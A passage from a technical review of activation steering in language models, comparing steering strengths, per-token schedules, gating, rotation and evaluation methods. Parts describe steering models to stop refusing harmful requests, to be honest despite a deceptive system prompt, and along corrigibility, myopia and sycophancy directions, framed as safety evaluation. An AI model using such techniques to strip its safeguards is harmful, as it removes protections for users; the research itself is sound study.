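| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can amplify dispositions the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but the ranking of the groups isn't stable. In the sweep over coefficients, stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits, reversing the order in this table.

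Steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models (Llama and one of OpenAI's GPT-4 series). Mean coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the strongest coefficients, they overstate the damage at a sensible setting. Even so, with averages this low, the small leads in the table can't be counted as wins for steering, because the trait scores don't measure whether the answers were useful.

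Hallucination is hard to place on either axis. Steering raised its score by more than 60 points over prompting, but Braun and colleagues found that invented facts are an early symptom of steering too hard, whatever the target. Some of the gain may therefore be damage that looks like the target behaviour.

In a further test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that more data makes a vector more stable. But they also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, which could also explain the result. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, even if its direction is no better. Plotting effect against coherence would separate the two explanations, because a change in length alone would not change that curve.

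### Curves that differ by target

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) plotted strength sweeps for seven targets on one task. The model had to write a single question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. Steering was meant to make it ask about criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives, depending on the target. The steering vectors combined SAE features, chosen so that the features' firing rates would move towards those in example questions of the target kind.

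A judge (Qwen3.6-27B) sorted the questions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated from 200 topics into the seven kinds and rated their fluency and form from 0 to 5. For every target, the share of questions of the right kind rose with the steering coefficient, and the rating fell when the coefficient was large. For five targets, the share had risen considerably before the rating fell. For causes and evidence, the rating began to fall at smaller coefficients.

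Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely asks those two kinds of question, so steering has to push it further from its normal behaviour. However, early damage on the coefficient axis turned out to say little about the final trade-off. The next table gives the best share of the right kind among settings with a rating of at least 4.5, with the results of simply asking for that kind of question. (Two targets are left out.)

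| Kind of question | Steering: share, rating | Prompting: share, rating | Which dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 0.44, 4.72 | 0.86, 4.77 | Prompting |
| Scope | 0.50, 4.63 | 0.38, 4.89 | Neither |
| Consequences | 0.97, 4.57 | 0.95, 4.79 | Neither |
| Evidence | 0.85, 4.72 | 0.55, 4.08 | Steering |
| Alternatives | 0.90, 4.60 | 0.77, 4.08 | Steering |

Questions about evidence and causes both lost quality early in the sweep, but steering worked well for evidence and badly for causes. At best, the share of questions that were about causes was about 0.7, and the strengths that reached it made the questions worse. Causes are not inherently difficult, since steering Gemma-2-9B at layer 31 produced the right kind of question every time, with a rating of 4.96.

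This is the opposite of SteerScope's result for some targets, since steering beat prompting on both counts. Part of the difference comes from how the two were compared. Steering's score was the best from a range of coefficients and two other settings, all tested on the same 200 topics, while prompting used a plain instruction. But with 200 topics, picking the luckiest setting can't produce a 30-point lead like the one for evidence.

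The measure of degradation is also much narrower here. The model wrote only one short question, so errors had little room to build up. The rating covers only language and form, and the judge is instructed to ignore whether the questions fit the topic when sorting them. A well-written question about evidence could therefore get full marks on both axes even if it was on the wrong topic.

### A sweep with no visible cost

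Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a curve that rises and stays high. They steered a model's choice of tool, for example from a weather service to a web search. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over two or three requests that need that tool. The steering vector is the target tool's average minus the original tool's.

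In a sweep of α from 0.3 to 3.0 on 20 pairs of tools, all eight instruction-tuned models of at least 4 billion parameters had zero accuracy at 0.3, between 85% and 100% at 0.7, and 100% from 1.0 upwards. One would expect the jump at about α = 0.5, because steering at α = 1 turns the average state for one tool into the average state for the other. By interpolation, the models crossed 50% accuracy at strengths of 0.50 to 0.61.

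This experiment doesn't show that strong steering is safe for tool calls, because it could hardly have detected any harm. Wu and colleagues added the vector once, at the last layer and the last prompt token, which directly changes only the scores for the first generated token. The model computes everything after that from the unedited prompt and the tokens written so far. Once the target's first token has the highest score, tripling α doesn't change the rest of the call, at least when the model always picks the most probable token.

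The scoring was just as narrow, since it checked only the tool's name. Wu and colleagues did not count malformed calls, because their generations stopped after a fixed number of tokens, and that limit alone could cut a call off halfway.

Scoring only the first token of a tool's name can count a wrong name as correct. Four of the fifteen tools in the main experiment have names that begin with "get", so a model steered from weather to news can write "get" and then finish the name of the weather tool. At α = 0.7, the eight models wrote the target's full name for 56% to 78% of pairs, but they got the first token right for 81% to 100%.

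A separate check on 30 pairs looked at the arguments. After steering, Gemma 3 4B wrote arguments that fitted the new tool in 70% of cases, compared with 87% for its original calls. Writing the new tool's name into the prompt, without steering, also gave 70%. The loss therefore seems to come from calling a tool that doesn't suit the request. For example, when asked to set an alarm for 7am and steered towards stock prices, the model looked up Apple's share price, which is a valid call but doesn't set the alarm.

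Only the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has no instruction tuning, showed any sign of decline at high strength. Its success rate peaked at 80% at α = 1 and fell to 65% at α = 3. With 20 pairs, that is a drop from 16 successes to 13, which could easily be chance.

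## How should a strength be chosen, and does varying it by token reduce the cost?

A sweep gives a whole curve, but anyone who deploys a steering vector has to pick one strength from it. Four rules are in common use:

- Merge effect and quality into one score and take the strength where it peaks, as *AxBench* does with its harmonic mean.
- Set a limit on cost, discard every strength that breaks it, and take the largest effect among the rest.
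- Set a KL budget and search for the strength that produces that much KL divergence on neutral text. The effect plays no part in the choice.
- Make the push a set fraction of the residual stream's typical length at the steered layer, which needs no sweep.

Here is an invented sweep of steering strengths for a unit vector at a layer where activations typically have length 20. Effect and fluency are scored from 0 to 1, and the unsteered model scores 1 for fluency.

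| Strength | Effect | Fluency | Harmonic mean | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The harmonic mean peaks at a strength of 8. Requiring fluency of at least 0.90 lowers the choice to 6, which reduces the effect by a quarter and the fluency loss by more than half. A KL budget of 0.05 nats gives a strength of about 4.5, where the effect is only about 0.4. Setting the strength to half the typical length gives 10, where more than half the fluency is lost. The four rules give different answers for the same vector and data because each weights fluency differently. A limit on fluency loss or KL at least makes that weighting explicit, which the harmonic mean does not.

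Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength that doesn't cause clear degeneration, where the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens or predicts much the same thing whatever the prompt. The second is to search up to that ceiling for the strength with the most concept presence, subject to a limit on quality loss, such as the rise in loss on fixed text. In the table, the ceiling might be 8, and the second step would pick 6 or 8 depending on the limit. The first step should take little work, since both signs of degeneration appear in next-token probabilities and nobody has to judge long answers.

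Steering has side effects even below the ceiling. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for the widest range of coefficients that didn't cause degeneration, for about 50 behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The ranges differed substantially between models. Steering one behaviour within its range still shifted roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours, out of the 67 that a judge scored. The median shift across the whole range was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

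### How narrow is the usable range?

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly offered Golden Gate Claude, a public demo of a model steered with an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32.

Louapre tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts and scored the outputs on AxBench's three ratings (concept, relevance and fluency), using a newer judge. Below a strength of 5, hardly anything changed. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower more often, but fluency and relevance fell abruptly. Above 10, the model wrote strings of the letter E, and even the concept rating dropped. The harmonic mean of the three ratings peaked at a strength of 8.5, a little over half the typical activation length of about 15.

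At that peak, concept, relevance and fluency averaged about 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0 out of 2, which gives an ordinary mean of 1.08. An unsteered model that scores 0, 2 and 2 has a mean of 1.33, so maximising the ordinary mean would have selected no steering. The harmonic mean avoids this problem, but its curve was very noisy even with 50 prompts per strength, so 8.5 is only an approximate optimum. On 400 other prompts, this setting scored 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower.

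The right strength also depended on the prompt. When a user asked the model who it was, it gave a good answer in the character of a large metal structure at strength 8 and gibberish at 11. When the user asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Half the activation length is not a safe default for other vectors. Sadeghi and Becker used a tenth on LLaMA-3.1-8B, though they wanted a small, controlled disturbance rather than as much of a concept as possible. A feature's maximum activation is no better as a guide. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times that maximum, which would mean roughly 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish and that the best strength was only 1.8 times the maximum.

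### Clamping or adding?

Louapre also clamped the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 to it. The concept rating rose and the other ratings did not get worse. *AxBench* had found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models.

Adding and clamping differ mainly where the feature is already active, which is on only 0.007% of tokens. On those tokens, adding can overshoot. It raises an activation of 4.77, the highest on record for this feature, to 13.3, while clamping sets it to 8.5. The risk grows as the answer mentions the tower more often, and Louapre allowed answers of 512 tokens, four times AxBench's limit. This might explain why clamping did better here, but less overshoot should improve fluency, and the improvement was in the concept rating.

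Louapre suspects that other features in the model suppress the concept and that clamping counteracts them. If the activation's component along the vector is sometimes below zero, raising it to 8.5 takes a push of more than 8.5, so clamping would simply be stronger on those tokens. Nobody has confirmed this. The two studies also use different models, SAEs and concepts, and one hand-picked feature may not behave like hundreds of automatically labelled ones.

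Louapre tested clamping only at 8.5, the best strength for adding, which if anything put clamping at a disadvantage. Adding more strongly would have reduced fluency, so clamping seemed to reach a combination of concept strength and fluency that adding could not, for this one feature. A lower temperature and a mild repetition penalty helped fluency more clearly than clamping did, reducing repetitive loops without weakening the concept.

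### Is a constant push wasteful?

Constant-strength steering applies the same strength to a token that settles the topic of an answer as to one that merely finishes a word. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a steering prompt instead changes the activations of some tokens strongly and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Their method therefore varies its strength by token, and its advantage over other steering methods was clearest among highly coherent answers.

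Varying steering strength by token can reduce the damage to fluency and capability, depending on which tokens are steered. At small strengths, the effect on behaviour grows in proportion to strength, while the damage grows with the square of the strength. If all tokens influence the behaviour equally and a method steers a random fifth of them, it needs five times the strength on each to keep the same total effect. This does 25 times the damage per steered token and five times the damage overall. If only a fifth of the tokens influence the behaviour, steering just those at the original strength has the same effect as steering every token, with a fifth of the damage.

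More generally, if steering token t with strength α has an effect of eα and a cost of ½cα², the cheapest schedule for a given total effect is

αₜ ∝ eₜ / cₜ

This leaves out the influence of one token on the next, but it shows that a variable method must find the tokens where steering has the most effect per unit of damage.

A method that varies strength by token can also appear to do less damage simply because it steers less overall. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty after a system prompt had told it to deceive. A fixed coefficient on every token raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100, with coherence at 89. Applying the same coefficient only to response tokens gave slightly better coherence, at 91, but raised honesty only to 38.

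### Setting the strength at each generation step

The early example is dynamic activation composition, from Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. Before each new token, the method computes one next-token distribution without steering and another with a strong push of α = 2. It keeps the most probable tokens from both, computes the KL divergence between the trimmed distributions, and uses the result as α for that step, up to a maximum of 2. If the model is already writing Italian, a push towards Italian changes little, so KL is near zero and so is the strength. (Nothing in particular makes one nat of KL the right amount for a strength of 1.)

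Tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct compared this with three simpler schedules. Steering only the first token mostly failed. For example, when asked for two kinds of desert, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering worked at moderate strength, but at α = 4 it produced Italian words that made no sense together. Steering that faded linearly to zero did less damage to output perplexity than constant steering with the same starting strength.

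Scalena and colleagues then steered for two properties at once, such as language and informality. The dynamic method gave the best balance of effect and perplexity in most cases, and its strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. This is decent evidence for steering early and then stopping, but weaker evidence for using the KL calculation to set the strength. The main comparison used one setting per method, and the linear fade was still steering in the middle of the answer, when the dynamic method had largely stopped. Replaying the dynamic method's average schedule on every prompt would show whether the KL calculation adds anything beyond the early timing. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes fixed schedules that could be used for this test, including constant strength for the first few tokens and exponential decay.

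*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), a later adaptation of dynamic activation composition, nearly reverses its rule. At each step, it uses the largest of several candidate strengths that keeps KL from the unsteered prediction under a threshold. It therefore steers weakly where the vector would change the next-token prediction a lot, which is where dynamic activation composition steers strongly. This limits the damage at any one token, but it may also block the few tokens where the behaviour would have begun.

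### Steering only when the input calls for it

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, leave the steering vector alone and learn when to use it. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each steered layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text, with only 32 examples of each in the toxicity tests. During generation the classifier gives every token a number g between 0 and 1. For ordinary vector addition the update becomes

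h ← h + gαv

so a token that resembles the unwanted examples gets nearly the full push and a neutral one gets almost none.

The researchers tried to reduce toxic output in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three steering methods and varying α with and without the gate. At any level of toxicity, the gated versions kept higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the lowest toxicity that contrastive activation addition reached while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

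| Model | Unsteered | Constant push | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

DSAS has the better curve on these axes. A weaker average push cannot explain its advantage, because the constant method did not match its result within those limits at any strength in the sweep.

The axes favour DSAS, though, because Wikipedia and MMLU are neutral text, where the gate should stay shut. The result therefore shows that DSAS protects inputs that needed no steering, but it reveals little about the quality of steered answers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also demonstrated the gate with contrastive activation addition, steering a model away from bananas. The gated model continued a fairy tale sensibly, while the ungated one drifted into programming. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves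 bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit but wrote "He lives in the file". The gate had limited the damage to the banana prompt, which is useful if such prompts are rare. It would help much less with a vector meant to change every answer, because the gate would rarely close.

### Moving tokens to a target

Herbster and colleagues' two adaptive methods adjust each token according to how far it already leans towards the wanted trait. Both project the token's activation onto the steering direction and compare the resulting number with a boundary that a classifier learned from honest and dishonest answers. Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. The target method moves every token below the boundary to one chosen value, much like a conditional clamp. The mirror method reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, so a token just below it hardly moves.

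In this made-up example the boundary is 0, the target is 4 and the fixed push is 8:

| Projection before steering | Fixed push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed push sends the token that needed no help furthest of all.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, both larger than the models in most steering studies. They measured loss by scoring the first 50 tokens of each steered answer with the unsteered model under a benign system prompt. This loss is the logarithm of the output's perplexity, not a loss on fixed text. In the honesty tests on Llama, the loss rose at high fixed coefficients, while for the target and mirror methods it was lowest near the chosen strengths.

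The methods differed more in response length. With compassion as the target, strong fixed steering lengthened Llama's answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024, while the target and mirror methods kept answers no longer than normal. But the lengthening happened at coefficients of 4 and above, and the chosen fixed coefficient was 2. Fixed steering didn't lengthen Qwen's answers. The length result therefore mostly shows the risk of setting a fixed coefficient too high.

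The researchers chose operating points with the strongest trait expression that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Each entry below gives Llama's trait score, coherence and change in MMLU accuracy in points.

| Method | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75, 89, −13 | 78, 87, −7 |
| Target | 77, 87, −16 | 75, 91, −4 |
| Mirror | 62, 89, −3 | 71, 95, 0 |

The mirror method lost the least MMLU accuracy and had the smallest effect in both columns, so these points alone can't show that its curve is better. For honesty, the mirror and target methods both ran at the top of their tested ranges with coherence still above the limit, so the limit didn't determine their strengths, and a wider sweep might have chosen stronger settings.

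On Llama, tokens from ordinary exam questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, and the target method moves the ones below it all the way to the target. This may explain the method's large drop in MMLU score when steering Llama for honesty. On Qwen, the drop was at most about 0.6 points.

Other comparisons are more favourable to the adaptive methods. For compassion on Qwen, the mirror method scored 78 against 71 for the fixed push, with the same coherence and a smaller MMLU loss. Steering Llama away from toxicity gave a clearer result, because the researchers tested a range of strengths and compared the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, where a win rate of 50% means no loss. The fixed push fell to 37% at its weakest setting and to 6% by α = 3, the coefficient they chose for reducing toxicity. The mirror method stayed between 49% and 53% at every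 strength, though its non-toxicity score was 79 against 85 for the fixed push. Its smaller loss on ordinary requests can't be explained by weaker steering alone, although the toxicity scores and win rates came from different layers. As with DSAS, the benefit is on requests that needed little correction.

For honesty on Qwen, the fixed push scored 80, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method, at about the same coherence. Honest and dishonest activations overlapped more than compassionate and dismissive ones, and a method that relies on a boundary between two sets of activations works less well when they overlap.

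*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also picks a separate strength for each activation, to try to move the activation into a region associated with the target language. The method's advantage over a tuned fixed strength was larger on unfamiliar kinds of token. The test measured how often the model switched between English and Chinese, so it is evidence that the method steers more accurately, but it leaves open whether the method reduces the loss of fluency or capability.

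### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a very large steering vector makes the residual stream vector h so long that updates from later layers have little effect. Rotation avoids this by turning h through a chosen angle without changing its length. Rotation also has a maximum strength, because h can't turn more than 180 degrees from its original direction.

These methods still require choosing an angle, and a single target angle can force a large turn on a token unrelated to the concept. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales each token's target by how closely its activation already aligns with the steering direction, then restores the original length. *One Token Can Be Enough* points out that setting the target alignment to zero still changes the activation, so a schedule has to skip the operation to switch such a method off.

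*Angular Steering* rotates the normalised input to each part of a layer within a fixed plane. It tested rotations around the full circle in steps of 10° on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Models of 7 billion and above stayed coherent at every angle tested, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards the behaviour, kept perplexity closer to the unsteered level. The two versions were compared at the same angles, not at the same size of effect on behaviour, so part of the improvement may come from rotating fewer activations.

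Benchmark scores mostly held up under the adaptive version, except on Qwen2.5-3B between 160° and 280°. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so at 66% accuracy the standard error is nearly 5 points, enough to hide a loss that would matter to users.

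## Why are reported steering successes hard to compare?

Suppose that method A has an effect of 2α at strength α and a KL divergence of 0.4α² on neutral text, while method B has an effect of α and a KL divergence of 0.05α². Method A looks better when the two are compared at the same strength, but B has the larger effect at the same KL divergence.

| Held fixed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
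| Strength of 1 | Effect 2, KL 0.40 | Effect 1, KL 0.05 |
| KL of 0.2 nats | Effect 1.41, at α = 0.71 | Effect 2, at α = 2 |
| Effect of 1 | KL 0.10, at α = 0.5 | KL 0.05, at α = 1 |

At equal strength (α = 1), A has twice the effect of B, but only because one unit of its coefficient produces eight times as much KL. When both have the same KL, K, A's effect is √(10K) and B's is √(20K), so B's is 1.41 times as large for as long as these formulas hold.

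Several studies remove this problem by comparing methods at the same KL. But studies also differ in how they measure the effect, how they choose the strength, which models they steer and what they compare steering with.

### Answer probabilities and written answers

Many results for contrastive activation addition come from multiple-choice questions, where the effect is a change in the probability of one answer letter. That effect may not carry over to written answers, which are mostly what users read.

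In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it, and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose the answer that authorised the change when the question listed two options, but when the question listed none, it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

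They argue that a good evaluation should meet four requirements:

- It tests open-ended generation, in contexts similar to those where people will use the steered model.
- It takes account of the model's token probabilities as well as the text it happens to produce.
- It measures effects in a way that allows comparison between behaviours. Counting wedding words works for a wedding vector, but corrigibility has no such word list.
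- It compares the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

A test of a myopia vector, meant to make the model prefer short-term rewards, shows why the second requirement matters. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and the model had to complete a sentence saying which it would prefer. Steering seemed to have failed because the model wrote "latter", but "immediate" had the same probability, 0.39, and the short-term words among the ten most likely tokens totaled 0.56. With random sampling, the steered model would have started a short-sighted answer more than half the time.

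For their main test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write continuations that matched or opposed each behaviour. They then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each continuation. The table covers the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model leaned least towards the behaviour. Positive numbers are good in both columns. Inference-time intervention steers selected attention heads.

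| Method and target | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive activation addition, sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

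The myopia vector made both kinds of text less likely. It reduced the likelihood of the opposing text more, so the steering would look successful if measured only by the gap between the two.

Pres and colleagues conclude that contrastive activation addition works less well than earlier reports suggested. Their evidence is limited because they used one model, one layer and a fixed multiplier of 2, and another strength might have worked better. They also rescaled the steered and unsteered likelihoods separately, which makes the size of the numbers hard to interpret. Their test only partly meets their own first requirement, because it scores text that GPT-4 wrote, which is only a rough substitute for reading what the steered Llama model writes.

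Newer studies show more clearly how much the scoring rule matters. In Wu and colleagues' tool-calling tests, the gap between first-token and full-name scores grew with the number of tools. With 150 tools, the first token was right almost every time, but the full name was right only 20% to 25% of the time.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem with questions about political opinions in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of how steering affects safety-related behaviour. Steered models often wrote something other than one of the permitted answers. Scoring the written answers gave very different results from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the researchers switched to probabilities for those questions. As with MMLU, though, comparing probabilities doesn't show when a model has stopped answering the question.

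### Averages can hide movement in the wrong direction

A vector that moves every prompt by 1 has the same average effect as one that moves 60% of prompts by 2 and the other 40% by −0.5. Someone who needs dependable behaviour would much prefer the first vector.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the second pattern is common. The researchers applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. For each dataset, they built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others, mostly at α = 1. They measured the effect as the change in the logit difference between the answer that matched the behaviour and the one that didn't.

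The researchers tried seven prompt formats for building the vectors, varying whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. All seven had a positive average effect, but depending on the format, 29% to 43% of test samples moved in the wrong direction. This share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. On the six hardest datasets, some formats had a negative average effect.

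A larger coefficient is unlikely to fix this. For small pushes, the shift on each prompt is roughly proportional to α, so doubling α also roughly doubles the shifts in the wrong direction. A wrong-way shift doesn't necessarily change the answer, though. If the matching answer leads by five logits, losing half a logit makes little practical difference. The study also measured only answer logits on one fairly old model, so the percentages may not apply to written answers or newer models.

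The steering vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and they worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the vector. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that adding one fixed direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

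The choice of behaviours can therefore determine how good a method looks. A paper that tested only the six easiest of these datasets would make a method look much more reliable than a paper that tested all 36, even if both used identical code. Readers also can't infer much about a vector from the name of the method. Vectors that Braun and colleagues built from the same samples with different prompt formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet performed about equally well on average.

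The same is true of tool calling. Wu and colleagues' steering succeeded for only 23% to 37% of pairs on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, much less often than on their own list of tools. Many ToolBench names share a first word, and steering usually reached the right group of tools but often picked the wrong tool within it.

### How the strength was chosen

Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that steering strength is currently chosen by ad hoc tuning. Some studies barely tune it, including the two by Pres and Braun, one of which used a multiplier of 2 and the other mostly 1. Others try many values. For example, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares ways to collect the activations for a steering vector, reports the best success rate over a grid of layers and strengths.

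Scoring the best of many settings on the same prompts used to choose it makes it look better than it is, as in the earlier AxBench example.

Suppose a researcher tries 50 combinations of layer and strength, all with a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the highest score will be about 66% with 50 prompts per combination and about 55% with 500. Results at neighbouring strengths usually resemble each other, which makes the real bias smaller, but the bias still favours whichever method has more settings to try.

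Siu and colleagues avoided tuning on their test data by using 40% of each steered dataset to build vectors, 10% to choose the layer and strength, and 50% for the final test. SteerScope chooses its strengths on the full evaluation set, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, because SteerScope chooses only one strength per method across many concepts and prompts.

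Test data can also leak into the vector. In experiments on real programming interfaces, Wu and colleagues built the tool vectors from the same requests they used for testing. To check for leakage, they repeated the experiments on three models with separate requests.

Even with separate test prompts, choosing one strength per concept gives higher scores than choosing one for the whole method. Suppose steering toward one concept succeeds 80% of the time at α = 4 and 40% at α = 8, another concept shows the reverse, and both succeed 60% of the time at α = 6. Tuning each concept separately gives an average of 80%, while using any one of these strengths for both gives 60%. The 80% figure is fair for someone who can tune every vector before using it, but the 60% figure is more relevant to a product that lets users request new concepts at any time.

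An untuned method, by contrast, looks worse than it is if its strength is poor. A paper that tunes its new method on the test prompts and runs an older method at a default strength therefore exaggerates the improvement in two ways.

### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

Macocco and colleagues steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. In the base models, steering could insert the target concept but made the text substantially less fluent. In the instruction-tuned models, concept scores barely rose above those of the unsteered models, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models much harder to steer.

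Macocco and colleagues do not state a coefficient for any of the steering methods, and the only hyperparameter search they describe was for fine-tuning. We would also expect unchanged, almost perfectly fluent text if the steering were too weak. They suggest that instruction-tuned models follow the prompt so closely that they ignore the concept, but many of the prompts were as open as "Tell a story", so a model could follow the prompt and still write about a concept such as carrots. Macocco and colleagues themselves recommend a sweep for methods that allow one.

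Other researchers have steered instruction-tuned models much more strongly. Yang and colleagues, Izawa and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tried a range of strengths and found large effects.

Direct comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models point in different directions:

- Wu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions were mostly easier to steer, with the smallest advantage at 27 billion parameters. Some of the base models wrote tool calls poorly even without steering, which probably explains part of the difference.
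- *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steers with function vectors, which make a model perform a simple task such as giving antonyms. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral, and it helped in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and task.
- *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares seven pairs of models steered towards explaining things by analogy. Gemma-2 base models hardly improved, but Qwen-2.5 base models did respond, so instruction tuning was not necessary for steering to work.

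*From Geometry to Behavior* reports a high KL divergence for its Gemma-2 models, which makes its result more informative than the failure Macocco and colleagues saw. Steering clearly changed the Gemma-2 models' predictions without producing analogies, so it was not simply too weak. Measuring KL divergence on Macocco and colleagues' instruction-tuned models would show whether the same was true there.

 

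Untuned strength probably explains only some of the disagreement. Even with a full sweep, the difference of means had only a small effect on Yang and colleagues' two models. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. A tool-calling vector only has to change the first token of a name, whereas Macocco and colleagues' vectors had to bring carrots or golf into a passage of up to 100 tokens. Sweeping α on both versions of the same model and comparing them at equal KL would show how much of the gap comes from strength.

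### Better than what?

The unsteered model is the easiest baseline to beat. A gain over it shows that steering changed the model's behaviour, but a random disturbance might have done the same.

Random directions test for this, but the result depends on how researchers scale them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors switched at most three of 210 tool pairs. Random directions scaled to produce the same KL divergence as the real vector are a stricter control. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy test, they had about a quarter of the real vector's effect on average.

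Yang and colleagues include another random control, in which they split the training examples into two groups at random and use the difference between the groups' mean activations as the vector. This keeps the vector within the range of real activations but removes its connection to the concept. But with many examples, the two means will be almost the same, so the vector will be very short unless researchers rescale it.

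A written prompt is the most useful baseline for anyone deciding whether to use steering at all, and whether steering beats it depends on the goal. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, but that all three steering methods were better than both at reducing toxicity in answers to prompts designed to provoke it. The prompts used to reduce toxicity were fairly simple, and the researchers note that more sophisticated ones might close the gap.

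### Rankings change with the model and the behaviour

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with some further tests on smaller Qwen models. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests (as a test of how easily someone could remove that safeguard), to hallucinate less and to show less bias. If a model scores y before steering and y′ afterwards, the effectiveness on that dataset is

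(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

which is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 both count as 0.5. Side effects, which the researchers call entanglement, are the root mean square change in scores on the other behaviours. Squaring the changes means that improvements count as side effects too.

The next table shows which method had the highest ratio of effectiveness to entanglement in three sizes of Qwen-2.5. DIM removes a difference-of-means direction from the activations. ACE, a variant, moves activations to a reference level instead of removing the direction completely. PCA and LAT both add a principal component, but LAT adds one at several layers.

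| Target | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | DIM, 4.55 | ACE, 8.29 | ACE, 9.40 |
| Less hallucination | PCA, 2.09 | ACE, 3.11 | ACE, 1.16 |
| Less bias | LAT, 3.51 | LAT, 3.34 | LAT, 8.70 |

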